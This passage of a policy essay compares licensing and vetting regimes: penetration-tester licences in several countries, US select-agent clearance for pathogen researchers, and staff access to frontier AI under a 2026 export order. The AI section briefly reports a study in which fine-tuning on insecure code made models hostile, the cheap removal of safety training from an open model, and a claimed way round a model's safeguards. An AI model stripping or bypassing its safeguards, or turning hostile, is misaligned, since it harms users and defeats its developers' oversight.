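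Respondents to the consultation objected that individual licences would raise costs and worsen a shortage of skilled staff. That November the government dropped the individual licence for employees and the distinction between the two kinds of service. Parliament passed the Cybersecurity Act in February 2018, but the licensing rules did not take effect until April 2022.

Under the Act, anyone in the business of selling penetration testing or managed monitoring from a security operations centre needs a licence. The government chose these two services because providers get deep access to their clients' systems and because many organisations already bought them. A company applies once for the whole business, so its testers do not apply individually. Freelancers need a licence because they are the provider, but people who test only their own employer's systems do not need one.

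An applicant gives the licensing office details of the business and the people who run it, and the office decides whether they are "fit and proper". It can consider a conviction for fraud or dishonesty, a court judgment for breach of trust, bankruptcy, or a revoked licence. Because these criteria cover honesty and solvency, the office could license an incompetent firm with a clean record. It might also refuse a brilliant tester who has a conviction for hacking. Clients still have to judge skill from certificates, reputation and past work.

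When the scheme opened, a two-year licence cost S$500 for an individual and S$1,000 for a company, and early applicants paid half. Licence holders must keep a record of each job for at least three years, including who the client was and who did the work. An investigator can start from these records if a client later suspects a tester of misusing what he learned. Anyone who sells either service without a licence can be fined up to S$50,000, imprisoned for up to two years, or both. The office can also suspend or revoke a licence, or impose a smaller financial penalty on a holder who breaks its conditions.

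### Malaysia and Ghana

Malaysia adopted Singapore's list of two licensed services in regulations under its Cyber Security Act, which came into force in August 2024. Providing either service without a licence carries a fine of up to RM500,000, up to ten years in prison, or both, which is much heavier than the penalty in Singapore. Providers must keep their records for six years, twice as long as in Singapore. The shared list is convenient for firms that work in both countries, though they still need a separate licence in each.

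In March 2023, Ghana's Cyber Security Authority began using a 2020 Act to license companies that sell penetration testing, digital forensics, managed security, and advice on risk and compliance, among other services. It also accredits individual practitioners and establishments such as forensic laboratories. The authority first gave the industry until the end of September 2023 to comply, then extended the deadline to the end of the year.

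Ghana kept the individual check that Singapore abandoned. This suits a regulator that wants to know who is working in a young industry, and a register of practitioners has some value even if the test is easy. Ghana's system also comes closest to what the National Research Council warned about, because one authority has to decide what counts as competence in several different jobs and keep each standard current.

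### Britain as a demanding customer

The United Kingdom has no general licence for security testers. Under a scheme called CHECK, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals-intelligence agency GCHQ, approves companies to test the systems of government departments, other public bodies and critical infrastructure. Each company needs qualified people with security clearance to lead and carry out the tests. Companies outside the scheme can still test other systems, such as a supermarket's website.

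CHECK assesses testers' skills and vets them for trustworthiness. The government can require both because it is the customer. It also has an intelligence agency that knows how to break into computers, so it can judge a tester's work much better than most buyers can.

A newer body, the UK Cyber Security Council, awards professional titles at four levels: Associate, Practitioner, Principal and Chartered. Applicants show evidence of skill and experience in a specialism, such as security testing, and agree to a code of ethics. In 2022 the government consulted on giving the titles legal backing, possibly with a register of practitioners, but left them voluntary. The NCSC has, however, begun to rely on them when deciding who can lead or join a CHECK team, which gives testers who want government work a good reason to get one.

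### Why some of these schemes lasted

| Scheme | Who has to qualify | For what work | Why anyone applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas software engineering licence | The individual | Using the title and offering engineering services | Little reason, since most employees are exempt |
| Singapore's licence | The provider, including freelancers | Selling penetration tests or monitoring | Fine or prison for selling without one |
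| Malaysia's licence | The provider | Selling penetration tests or monitoring | Heavier fine or longer prison term |
| Ghana's licence and accreditation | Providers, establishments and individuals | Several kinds of security service | Legal requirement |
| CHECK | The company and the members of its test team | Testing government and critical systems under the scheme | Access to government customers |

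The schemes still in use mostly cover a service that an official can recognise. A regulator can tell from a contract whether a firm has sold a penetration test, whereas "software engineering" and "cybersecurity" are hard to separate from ordinary office work. Buyers can also ask for the licence before signing and complain afterwards. Outside Ghana, the provider bears the main responsibility, so the authority does not have to examine thousands of employees.

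Parnas's condition explains at least as much as any of these features. People apply in Singapore, Malaysia and Ghana because the law requires it, and in Britain because a large customer does. No law or large customer required the American examination. Ghana's individual accreditation also shows that a government can sustain a check on individuals if it is willing to make the check compulsory.

The Asian and Ghanaian licences remain in force, but that is a modest achievement, because they are only a few years old and a licence required by law can last for decades without improving anyone's work. Showing that clients now get better tests would require comparing the flaws that licensed testers miss with those that testers missed before licensing, and clients have good reasons not to publish that information.

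These licences also seldom cover research. A professor in Singapore who buys a phone, finds a way to break into it and publishes the method is not selling a penetration test, so she needs no licence. Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson likewise had no client for their work on Dual_EC_DRBG. A bug bounty hunter's work is closer to a licensed service, because the owner invites the test and pays for the result. A government that wanted to license the professor could not rely on most of what makes the Singaporean scheme workable. She has no contract for an official to inspect and no client to ask for her licence, and she often cannot know in advance that her work will turn out to be dangerous.

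## Clearing individual biologists to work with dangerous pathogens

Studying plague requires a sample of the bacterium, whereas a professor can look for flaws in a phone at home. American law controls research on dangerous pathogens mainly by restricting access to them. It lists more than 60 pathogens and toxins, called select agents. Only registered institutions may keep them, and the federal government must approve each person at those institutions by name before that person may handle them. Of the American research fields described so far, this one comes closest to licensing individuals, although the approval is only useful to someone who works at or visits a registered institution.

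### From a mail-order plague sample to a national list

In May 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, an Ohio man with training in microbiology and ties to the white supremacist group Aryan Nations, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from the American Type Culture Collection, which supplies microbes to laboratories. According to *Pathogen Security* (Morse, 2015), Harris faked a laboratory's letterhead and gave his home address. The collection shipped the vials, but its staff became suspicious when he called to complain about the delay. Police found the vials unopened in his car's glove compartment. No law barred private citizens from acquiring plague bacteria, so he pleaded guilty to wire fraud.

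Under a law Congress passed in 1996, rules that took effect the next year required laboratories to register before they shipped or received a listed agent. A laboratory that already had anthrax and never shipped it did not have to report it.

This gap mattered in the autumn of 2001, when someone sent anthrax spores through the US mail, infecting 22 people and killing five of them. The FBI asked the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which kept the register, for a list of every laboratory that held the anthrax bacterium, but what it received was probably incomplete. The USA PATRIOT Act of October 2001 then barred certain people from possessing select agents, and a 2002 Act on bioterrorism made laboratories register what they possessed and submit the names of everyone who would have access.

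### How a biologist gets access

The CDC and the Department of Agriculture run the system together as the Federal Select Agent Program. It works as follows:

1. An institution applies to register. It names the agents it wants, the rooms where it will keep them, the work it plans and the people who will have access. Inspectors visit before it receives a certificate, which it must typically renew at least every three years.
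2. The institution decides which of its staff have a legitimate need to handle the agents, and sends their names and identifying details, such as fingerprints, to the government.
3. An FBI unit carries out a security risk assessment on each person. This is an electronic search of records for a fixed list of disqualifying facts.
4. The programme grants or refuses access. Someone whom the FBI identifies as disqualified can appeal.
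5. The assessment expires after three years, and the person must then apply again. The statute, in the copy that CustomsMobile keeps, would allow up to five.

The PATRIOT Act disqualifies anyone who:

- is under indictment for, or has a conviction for, a crime that carries more than a year in prison;
- is a fugitive from justice;
- uses illegal drugs;
- is in the United States unlawfully;
- has a formal finding of mental incapacity against them, or a past committal to a mental institution;
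- is a citizen of a country that the State Department considers a repeated supporter of terrorism, unless they are a permanent US resident;
- has a dishonourable discharge from the armed forces.

Under the 2002 Act, officials can also limit or deny access to someone whom a law enforcement or intelligence agency reasonably suspects of terrorism, of knowing involvement with a violent organisation, or of working for a foreign power. Otherwise, the check covers recorded facts, such as an old fraud conviction, and would not detect a new grudge against an employer.

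At first the same rules applied to all agents, although some are much more dangerous than others. In 2010 President Obama told the agencies to identify the agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties. These are now called Tier 1 agents and include anthrax, plague, Ebola and smallpox. An institution that holds one must judge whether each person is suitable before giving them access, and keep assessing them afterwards. It must also brief staff every year on how to recognise and report suspicious behaviour, put three physical barriers around the agent, and restrict who can enter outside working hours. In 2024, 119 of the 230 registered institutions were approved for Tier 1 agents.

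### Eighteen refusals

8,902 people had approval at the end of 2024. The programme granted 4,210 approvals that year, including renewals, and refused 18 people, or about one for every 234 approvals. Seven of the 18 were in the country unlawfully, six had serious convictions, three used illegal drugs, one was under indictment and one had a formal finding of mental incapacity. Four appealed and none succeeded. Refusals had stayed between 10 and 30 a year since 2015.

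These figures do not measure how many attackers the check has stopped. None of the 18 refusals was for suspected terrorism, and most of the people refused had probably applied just to do their jobs. People with disqualifying records may never apply, because the rules are public and an employer can ask about such records first. The check could therefore deter more people than it refuses, but nobody can count them.

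The FBI runs the same search on a professor as on a technician, and does not assess whether either is good at the work. The institution must make sure that each has suitable education, training or experience. Inspectors can find that a laboratory trains its staff badly, but no national examiner tests a virologist's technique. The programme thus combines a company licence for the laboratory with personnel vetting for the people in it.

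Institutions rarely lose their registration. The programme carried out 196 inspections in 2024 and suspended or revoked no registrations. It reported 14 security matters to the FBI, nine of which involved a lost biological agent. One institution found the missing agent, and the other eight losses resulted from record-keeping errors, such as staff using up a sample without updating the inventory.

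Individuals have had a harder time. Popular Science's *Will Terror Laws Give Science a Chill?* describes Tom Foral, a graduate student at the University of Connecticut who kept anthrax samples that he should have destroyed. He faced prison and large fines, and was left with a record that could keep him out of the military. In 2003 Thomas Butler, a plague researcher at Texas Tech University, reported 30 vials missing, and the FBI arrested him. A jury acquitted him of most of the plague charges but convicted him of mislabelling a shipment to Tanzania and of dozens of financial offences that had little to do with safety. He went to prison for two years.

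Even so, researchers seem to accept regulation. Morse cites a survey in which 93.4 per cent of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these agents, and they rated the security risk assessment the most effective part of the rules. Many also worried that an accidental violation would damage their careers.

### Fewer papers for the money

The best-known attempt to measure the cost to science is by Dias, Reyes-Gonzalez and colleagues (2010), in *Effects of the USA PATRIOT Act and the 2002 Bioterrorism Preparedness Act*. They compared American research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the two laws. For a control they used *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium that causes infections in hospitals and is not a select agent. Their main measure of efficiency was the number of research papers for each million dollars of funding. Morse gives the averages, from which the last column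 follows:

| Organism | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 | Increase in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (unregulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

Dias and colleagues summarised this as a two- to fivefold increase in the cost of select agent research. Part of the increase would probably have happened anyway, since papers on *Klebsiella*, the control, also became more expensive. Dividing by the *Klebsiella* change leaves an increase of about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola.

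Vetting should not be blamed for all of the remainder. The government spent far more on defence against biological weapons after the anthrax letters, at about the same time as the new rules came in. A sudden rise in funding can lower the number of papers per dollar for years, because laboratories have to buy equipment and train people before they have results to publish. Morse adds that the study did not allow for changes in the kind of research, such as a shift towards expensive animal experiments in high-containment laboratories. The difference between anthrax and Ebola is also hard to explain by vetting alone, because both organisms came under the same personnel rules.

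The field grew in other respects. Dias and colleagues found more papers, more authors and more newcomers after 2002, though many of the newcomers did not stay. More institutions took part, and military laboratories worked more with others. International collaboration declined on anthrax but not on Ebola. In interviews, researchers complained more about paperwork and slow sample transfers than about losing partners. An earlier survey, from 2004 and 2005, found that about 40 per cent of select agent researchers had to spend research money on security upgrades.

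Morse reports that 13,171 people had access at the end of 2012, about 48 per cent more than in 2024. Between 2015 and 2024, 105 institutions gave up their registrations. The three that left in 2024 said they no longer needed the agents, which could mean that the rules had become too burdensome or that a project had ended. Joining can also take years. One institution that the programme approved in 2024 had applied in 2019.

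### The anthrax letters and Bruce Ivins

The FBI eventually concluded that someone in the field had sent the 2001 letters. Its suspect was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who had worked on anthrax vaccines for two decades at the Army's laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. Investigators found that the spores in the letters carried a mixture of genetic variants that matched a flask in his care. They also pointed to the long hours he spent alone in the laboratory at night shortly before the mailings, and they believed he had deliberately submitted a misleading sample. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, before prosecutors could charge him, and the Justice Department closed the case in 2010.

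No court tested this evidence, and there are serious doubts about it. More than 100 people had access to material from the flask, so the government had to rule out the others by ordinary detective work. A National Research Council panel found in 2011 that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the spores came from. In 2014 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised how the FBI had validated its genetic tests. Some of Ivins's colleagues doubted that he could have prepared so many spores without anyone noticing. The FBI had also spent years investigating the wrong man, Steven Hatfill, another scientist who had worked at Fort Detrick, and the government paid him a settlement worth about $5.8 million.

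If Ivins was guilty, a records check would not have stopped him. He had no disqualifying conviction, and psychiatric treatment is not a ground for refusal. The present checks began after the 2001 anthrax letters, but he worked with anthrax under them for years, so he must have passed one while the FBI was looking for the sender.

Closer supervision might have worked better. In 2011 a panel of psychiatrists and other experts who had read his medical records concluded that the Army should never have cleared him. He had given the Army permission to see those records, but nobody followed up. The panel was judging with hindsight, however, and its chairman had long advised the FBI. An official who read the same records in 1990 would have seen a troubled man who was good at his job, and might reasonably have let him continue.

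If the FBI had the wrong man, the case is much weaker evidence about vetting. The attacker used a strain that laboratories worked with, which still suggests it came from a laboratory. But in that case investigators could not know whether the attacker had been cleared, had stolen the culture from someone who had been, or had obtained it before anyone kept records.

### The advice against a national reliability programme

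After Ivins's death, officials considered whether everyone with access to select agents should join a personnel reliability programme, like those for people who handle nuclear weapons. In these programmes, supervisors and doctors continuously watch participants for signs of instability, alcohol or drug use, debt and changes in behaviour, and can remove them from duty immediately. The Army already had a version for its biological laboratories.

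The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, an expert panel that advises the US government, recommended against a national personnel reliability programme in May 2009. Its report, *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents*, found too little evidence that such measures catch dangerous insiders to justify a heavy new burden on research institutions. The board worried that intrusive monitoring would drive good scientists away from work the country needed. It preferred to strengthen the existing checks and encourage laboratories to take more responsibility for their staff. It also proposed shortening the list of select agents or dividing it by risk.

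A rough calculation supports the board's doubts. Suppose that one of the 8,902 people with approval in 2024 was planning an attack, and that a psychological screen could identify 90% of such people while wrongly flagging only 1% of the others. It would have a 90% chance of identifying the attacker, but it would also flag about 89 harmless people. No known screen is likely to be that accurate, because there have been too few attackers to learn from. A false alarm could end a scientist's career, and colleagues who had seen that happen might hide their depression instead of getting help.

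The Tier 1 rules were a compromise. They require continuing assessment only of people who work with the most dangerous agents, and they leave that assessment to each institution. One advantage is that colleagues know a person better than an official in Washington does. But an institution may be reluctant to suspend a scientist who brings in large grants, and a person whom one employer quietly lets go may find work at another.

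### A proposal to license biologists and their experiments

*Controlling Dangerous Pathogens* (2007), by John Steinbruner and three colleagues at the University of Maryland, proposed compulsory licences for individuals and facilities that do certain kinds of research. To get one, a biologist would have to pass a background check and show technical qualifications and safety training. Each relevant project would also need approval from independent reviewers before it began. A local body would review work of potential concern, a national body would review work of moderate concern, and an international authority would decide on the few projects that could create an extremely dangerous pathogen.

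The scheme would have judged the experiment as well as the researcher's competence and trustworthiness. It would also have covered companies and government laboratories, however they were funded. Steinbruner's group wanted to judge research by what it might produce, since a list of known pathogens can miss the most worrying results. In 2001, for example, Australian researchers reported that they had accidentally made mousepox lethal to vaccinated mice. Mousepox does not infect people, and the team was looking for a way to control pests, so a review of the virus and the researchers' records would have found no cause for concern.

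Unexpected results also pose a problem for the proposal. Reviewers can stop an experiment only if they foresee the danger, and the mousepox researchers themselves did not. Supporters could reply that earlier publications contained hints that an independent virologist might have noticed, and that a licensed researcher would at least have a duty to report a surprising result. This seems right for some experiments, but it makes the reviewer's judgement more important than the licence.

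Politics was probably a bigger obstacle, and the United States did not adopt the proposal. In 2001 it had rejected an inspection system for the treaty that bans biological weapons, partly to protect secret defensive work and commercial information. It was unlikely to let an international panel veto its own research in 2007. Delay is another objection, because an approval that takes months is of little use during an epidemic. The proposal would have limited this problem by applying the strictest review to very few projects, though someone would still have had to decide which ones.

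As early as 1900, Germany's Reich Epidemic Act required scientists who wanted to work with dangerous pathogens to meet educational standards and get a state licence. Germany's present law on infectious diseases generally requires a relevant degree and at least two years of practical experience, but lets others work under a permit holder's supervision. Morse notes that Germany treats this mainly as a matter of public health, and its rules cover more organisms than the American list. Germany also requires something like a security clearance for the most dangerous group. The long survival of Germany's system shows that licensing microbiologists for competence is practical, but not that it has prevented an attack.

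### Controls on experiments since 2025

The select agent rules restrict a few experiments directly. An institution needs specific approval to give certain agents drug resistance, to make genes for the most lethal toxins, or to combine parts of the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19. The programme received two such requests in 2024, both involving botulinum toxin, and approved both.

For most other risky experiments, the government has relied on conditions attached to its grants. A broader set of conditions was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered agencies to replace it within 120 days. He also ended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in countries such as China and Iran, and suspended funding for it in the United States until the new policy was ready. The term refers to experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or easier to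 spread. The National Institutes of Health put dozens of projects on hold that summer. The White House missed its September deadline for the replacement policy.

An institution that breaks the order can lose federal funding for up to five years. This is a severe penalty for a university, but a privately funded company has no federal funding to lose. For privately funded research, the order could only ask officials to draw up a strategy. A virologist with a valid FBI clearance may therefore be unable to run her experiment, while someone with private money could do similar work on an unlisted virus without clearance or federal review.

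The Federal Select Agent Program continued to operate in 2025, issuing 164 final inspection reports, 88 per cent of them within its target of 30 business days.

### A list of things in locked rooms

The programme can enforce its approvals because they concern physical objects. An inspector can ask which freezer holds the Ebola virus, compare its contents with the inventory, and check who has a key. An institution must get permission before it moves a sample, and the programme approved 231 transfers in 2024. These controls would not work for a mathematician's idea about how to break a cipher.

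Clearance restricts access most effectively for smallpox, which no longer circulates and is officially kept by only two laboratories in the world. It is much less effective for organisms that still live in the wild. Morse cites critics who point out that someone with modest training could isolate many select agents from nature. In 2024 laboratories reported to the programme that they had found the bacterium that causes tularaemia in 214 samples, mostly from sick people or animals, and the plague bacterium in 12. An unregistered laboratory has to destroy such a sample, transfer it or register to keep it, but the patient or animal will have carried the organism before anyone could be vetted for access to it.

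Inventories can also miss theft because microbes multiply. An insider could take a trace of a culture and grow more, leaving the original vial in place and the count correct. The programme received no reports of theft in 2024 or between 2004 and 2010, which is some reassurance that no vials went missing, but thefts of this kind could have gone unnoticed.

Biologists can now also build some viruses from their genetic sequences. The list covers genetic material that can produce an infectious select agent virus, but *Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* (2026) points out that this includes only whole genomes, not shorter sequences of concern. Someone could order individually legal pieces and try to join them. This takes skill and equipment, and possessing the finished virus without approval would be a crime, but that prohibition would apply only after the virus had been made.

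Laboratory equipment is easier to get than the agents. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness*, released in October 2026, reports that federal agencies sold some surplus laboratory equipment subject to export controls to buyers who appeared to be resellers between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. The chairman of the House Committee on Energy and Commerce warned that lone attackers or hostile states might have acquired it, though the auditors did not find that any had. The FBI check does not apply to these buyers or to people who use AI models for help with biology. Access to those models depends on the companies that run them.

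## Who may work on frontier AI, and the June 2026 order on foreign nationals

An engineer needs no official permission to help build a frontier AI model, whereas an American biologist needs FBI clearance to handle anthrax. The companies that train these models choose their own staff, and until June 2026 the US government mostly didn't interfere, apart from applying visa rules and ordinary export law.

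### Getting in without a licence

Most people enter the field by getting a job at one of these companies. Interviewers set programming and mathematics problems and ask candidates about their own research. The interviews test whether a candidate can do the work a particular team needs, and someone rejected by one company can apply to another. Employers like doctorates but don't require them. Alec Radford, the lead author of OpenAI's first GPT paper, had only a bachelor's degree. Chris Olah, who helped found Anthropic, never finished university but had become known for a blog that explained how neural networks work.

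Published work can replace a degree because other people can check it. In 2024 Keller Jordan, an independent researcher, started a public contest to train a small language model to a fixed standard as fast as possible on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting record was 45 minutes. Entrants published their code, so anyone could confirm a new time by renting the same chips for a few dollars. Jordan described his own training method, Muon, in a blog post, and OpenAI hired him. A record on a small model is only weak evidence that a method will work on a large one, since many shortcuts stop working as models grow. Muon also worked on a large model when the Chinese company Moonshot later used a version of it to train one with a trillion parameters.

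Unlike interviews, fellowships test how a person handles months of research that may not work. Anthropic pays fellows to work on a project for about four months under the supervision of its staff, and provides each with about $15,000 a month of computing. It doesn't require a doctorate, but applicants need the right to work in the United States, Britain or Canada. MATS, a non-profit programme, similarly pairs newcomers with established AI safety researchers. Places are scarce, and a referral from an insider helps with both fellowships and jobs, much as it does in the trust groups of computer security. Talented people in cities with no AI companies may not know anyone who could refer them.

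None of this is much evidence of whether a person is trustworthy. A referrer usually knows that a former colleague is capable and pleasant to work with. An employer can check a criminal record and ask new staff to sign a confidentiality agreement, but signing one is no better a test of trustworthiness than taking a loyalty oath was in the 1950s.

### The cost of computing power

Training a frontier model takes more computing power than almost any individual or university can buy, so skill alone isn't enough to work at the frontier. Meta reported that training Llama 3.1 405B, its largest model of 2024, took 30.84 million chip-hours on H100s. Princeton bought 300 H100s for its AI researchers that year, a large number for a university. Even running nonstop, those chips would have taken nearly 12 years to train Meta's model. At $2 per chip-hour, the training would have cost about $62 million,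 excluding salaries and failed experiments. Frontier models have become larger since then.

Access to computing power is the strictest of the informal barriers, because it takes money or an employer that has it. Researchers with neither have depended on donors. In 2020 a group of volunteers who met on the chat service Discord formed EleutherAI to build open language models. In 2022 they released one with 20 billion parameters, trained on chips that the cloud company CoreWeave provided. Several of them later worked for AI companies. Since 2024 the US government has run a pilot programme that gives academics computing time if reviewers approve their proposals, but a typical grant is far too small to train a frontier model.

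People inside the companies also compete for chips. When Jan Leike resigned in 2024 as a leader of OpenAI's team for controlling very capable AI, he wrote that the team had been "struggling for compute". Getting hired therefore doesn't guarantee that a researcher can run the experiment she joined to run. Managers decide which experiments to run, and a company has commercial reasons to prefer some to others.

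Open-weight models lower this barrier for some kinds of research. Their developers publish the weights, the numbers a model learns in training, so anyone with suitable hardware can run the model, retrain it or examine its internal workings for far less than it cost to make.

Outsiders have made important findings this way. In 2025 a team centred on Truthful AI, a small non-profit, trained models on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. The models then began giving hostile or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o, which the team retrained through a paid service. It also appeared in an open-weight model from Alibaba, and other groups could study it in models they controlled completely. OpenAI's researchers later studied the problem too.

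But an outsider with open weights has only the finished model. She usually can't repeat the original training with one thing changed, which is often the best way to learn why a model behaves as it does, and she can't examine a model that a company hasn't released. Open weights also help people who want to do harm. In 2023 researchers reported removing the safety training from one of Meta's open models for less than $200. Meta could not have stopped them by vetting its own staff, and no company can recall a model that others have downloaded. A company that keeps its weights private can switch a model off, as Anthropic had to do in June 2026.

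### The order of 12 June

On Tuesday 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Chow (2026), in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks*, reported that Fable 5 had extra safeguards and went to the public, while Mythos 5 went only to trusted partners. At 5.21 pm that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the letter required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any country, or releasing it to any foreign person, including those inside the United States.

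The government cited national security, and Anthropic understood the concern to be a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) replied that the evidence the company had seen involved a few minor, known software flaws that other public models could also find. The company said that almost nobody could release a new model if every model had to meet this standard. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statutory process with clear rules and technical evidence.

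Anthropic could not screen its users by nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone that evening. Americans lost access although the order did not cover them. The company's foreign staff also lost access, and Gold reported in *Anthropic suspends all access to Mythos model* that many of them would be unable to use the models. Anthropic could not easily claim that it didn't know which employees were foreign nationals, since American employers have to check that each new employee may legally work in the country.

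Accounts of the order differ on whom it excluded. Anthropic wrote "any foreign national", while Chow referred to the company's foreign-born employees. The deemed-export rule usually exempts citizens, permanent residents, and many refugees and people with asylum, which makes the group smaller. Under that exemption, an engineer born in Shanghai who had become an American citizen could keep working with Fable, as could a colleague with a green card. An engineer on a temporary work visa could not, whether from China or Canada.

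Under deemed-export rules, an aircraft manufacturer, for example, normally decides whether a particular drawing is controlled and then checks whether an employee from a particular country may see it. The June letter instead controlled the use of a whole AI model and made no distinction between countries. A guide in the National Law Review called it the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

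It also warned Anthropic's customers that they might themselves be releasing a controlled model to foreign persons. For example, an American retailer might build Fable into the tool its programmers use. If an Indian contractor in Ohio types a question and the tool passes it to Fable, the retailer may have released the model to him, even though he never opened an Anthropic account. The same could happen if an automated program forwarded his request. To comply, the retailer would have to know which of its systems called the model, who used each one, and each user's citizenship.

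The order could be issued quickly because export rules let the Commerce Department tell a single company by letter that it needs a licence, without first publishing a rule for everyone. The department had sent Nvidia such a letter in 2022 over chips for China. A letter is useful when officials fear immediate harm, but other companies learn little from it about what would get their own models restricted.

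### How the controls ended

The department eased the controls in stages. It separately approved Mythos 5 for a group of American organisations before lifting the remaining controls (Mitchell, *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access*, 2026). On 30 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a licence for Fable 5 or Mythos 5, "including deemed export" (Cyber Security News, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, 2026). Access began to return on 1 July. Lutnick said publicly that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure the model's "alignment" with American interests (Fortune, 2026), an explanation too vague for another company to follow.

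The order was poorly suited to the problem that Anthropic believed had prompted it, because an American citizen can exploit a hole in a model's safeguards as easily as a foreigner can. Officials could reasonably answer that foreign intelligence services are the most dangerous users. But such a service could open an account through an American front company, so a ban by nationality would mostly stop people who admit to being foreign. The shutdown kept the models from Americans who would misuse them only because Anthropic went further than the letter required.

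Officials had considered restricting staff more directly. Gold quotes a source who said that a ban on foreign nationals working on such models came up in early discussions of that June's executive order on AI but never reached a draft. Just Security cites a similar report in *The Information*, which said industry pressure had kept the idea out. The letter to Anthropic then had much the same effect as a ban on the company's foreign employees for 18 days. The letter's withdrawal does not prevent the department from sending another.

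### Checks that depend on what a person can reach

Companies in other industries have employed foreigners around controlled technology for decades. They use a technology control plan, which is a set of written procedures for who may see what, and under which conditions. In its guidance, the Commerce Department says it expects a plan to include management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training, and the company's own compliance checks.

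Just Security argues that AI companies should adapt these plans. The main technical change would be to log what employees ask the company's internal models and what the models answer. A chip manufacturer can log who opened a controlled file, but an AI model can produce controlled information that was never in any file. The logs could also help investigators reconstruct a leak, but they would be very sensitive, and someone would have to decide who may read them.

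The other part of the proposal grades vetting by the harm that a person's access would allow:

| What the employee can reach | Proposed check |
|---|---|
| Ordinary company work | Immigration status, and a search of government lists of restricted people |
| Unreleased models, or tests of a model's ability to help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons | A review of the person's contacts with certain foreign countries |
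| Raw model weights, or the power to disable safeguards | A detailed questionnaire, continuing checks, and an assessment adapted from government security clearances |

The middle level borrows from the arms export rules, which let some foreign companies share American defence technology with staff of other nationalities if they screen those staff for "substantive contacts". These include regular travel to certain countries, continuing contact with their agents or nationals, and business ties there. Screening at the top level would cover loyalty to another country and money troubles that could make someone easy to bribe.

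This is fairer than a ban based on nationality, because a person's conduct counts and most staff would face little more than a database search. Nationality would still matter, though. A Chinese researcher who phones her parents every week and flies home each New Year has continuing foreign contact and regular foreign travel. A sensible reviewer would not count that against her, but a nervous company might, because it would be blamed for a leak but not for denying her a promotion. The strictest checks would also produce false alarms, as a national screen for biologists would have done, but limiting those checks to the few people who can copy a model's weights keeps the number down.

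Just Security's plan is also limited because it mainly covers foreign staff. Peter Williams, who sold hacking tools to a Russian broker, was from Australia, one of America's closest allies. A company worried about theft of its weights would have good reason to put its American employees through the top level as well.

### One application for each person

Some employees would still need a government licence. Export rules let nationals of partner countries receive certain technology without one, but have no comparable exception for Chinese nationals. The employer has to apply for each person separately and send a résumé, which officials read for signs that the person might pass the technology on. They can make approval depend on the company's control plan. The employee has to stay away from the controlled work until officials decide.

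This is the closest thing to an individual licence in American AI. It names one person, who may not receive the technology without it. But it doesn't test competence, and expertise in weapons-related physics might well make officials more cautious. It is also tied to an employer, so a researcher can't take it to a new company the way a surgeon can take a licence to a new hospital in the same state.

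The arms export rules create a harder problem because officials have a policy of refusing licences for Chinese nationals, and a company can't always predict whether a model's answer will contain ordinary controlled technology or technical data about weapons. Just Security therefore expects that companies may have to keep some staff out of tests designed to draw weapons information from a model. This would be a real loss for someone who specialises in such tests, but she could still do most other research.

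Most frontier AI companies have their headquarters in California, where employment law hinders deeper background checks. Under the state's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act, an employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must first tell the person in writing what the inquiry will cover and get written permission. The person can then ask for a copy of the report. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, a non-profit that works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these rules can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see a counterintelligence assessment.

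He has a point that the report would show a candidate working for a foreign service what investigators know. For everyone else, the right to a copy is the main protection against a mistake. A researcher who shares a name with a suspect, or whose cousin works for a Chinese ministry, can't correct a report that she never sees. Federal law also limits what employers may do in the name of export control. In 2023 General Motors paid $365,000 to settle Justice Department claims that its checks had discriminated against non-citizens who were entitled to work.

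Just Security suggests two ways around the California Act. Government investigators could keep the sensitive information and give the company only a recommendation about access, or Congress could override the state's disclosure rules for a narrow set of AI jobs. Either change would need a way to appeal to someone who can see the evidence. The federal programme for dangerous pathogens already allows appeals by people the FBI disqualifies.

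### National Security Presidential Memorandum 11

The government had already offered to help with vetting. About a week before the letter to Anthropic, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which deals mostly with how the armed forces and intelligence agencies should use AI. Section 4(c) gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency 120 days to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced American models. These partnerships "may include" help with vetting personnel. They may also include shared threat intelligence, practice attacks on AI systems, and better data-centre security.

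The memorandum doesn't require companies to vet anyone, and it sets no standard for who should pass. It creates no licence and gives agencies no new power to remove an engineer from a project. Its offer is still useful, because the government knows whether a candidate's former business partner is a foreign intelligence officer, which a company searching public records would probably miss.

It is harder to say how voluntary the help would be in practice. A company that sells to the Pentagon may not feel free to ignore official advice about an employee, just as Xerox may not have felt free in 1989 to ignore the NSA's preference that it not publish a paper. The company could easily comply by moving the employee to other work without ever explaining why.

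Vetting also does not address some of the listed threats. Section 4(c) mentions "malicious distillation", in which a rival asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains its own model on the answers, which an outsider can do with only an account.

### Lost researchers and lost secrets

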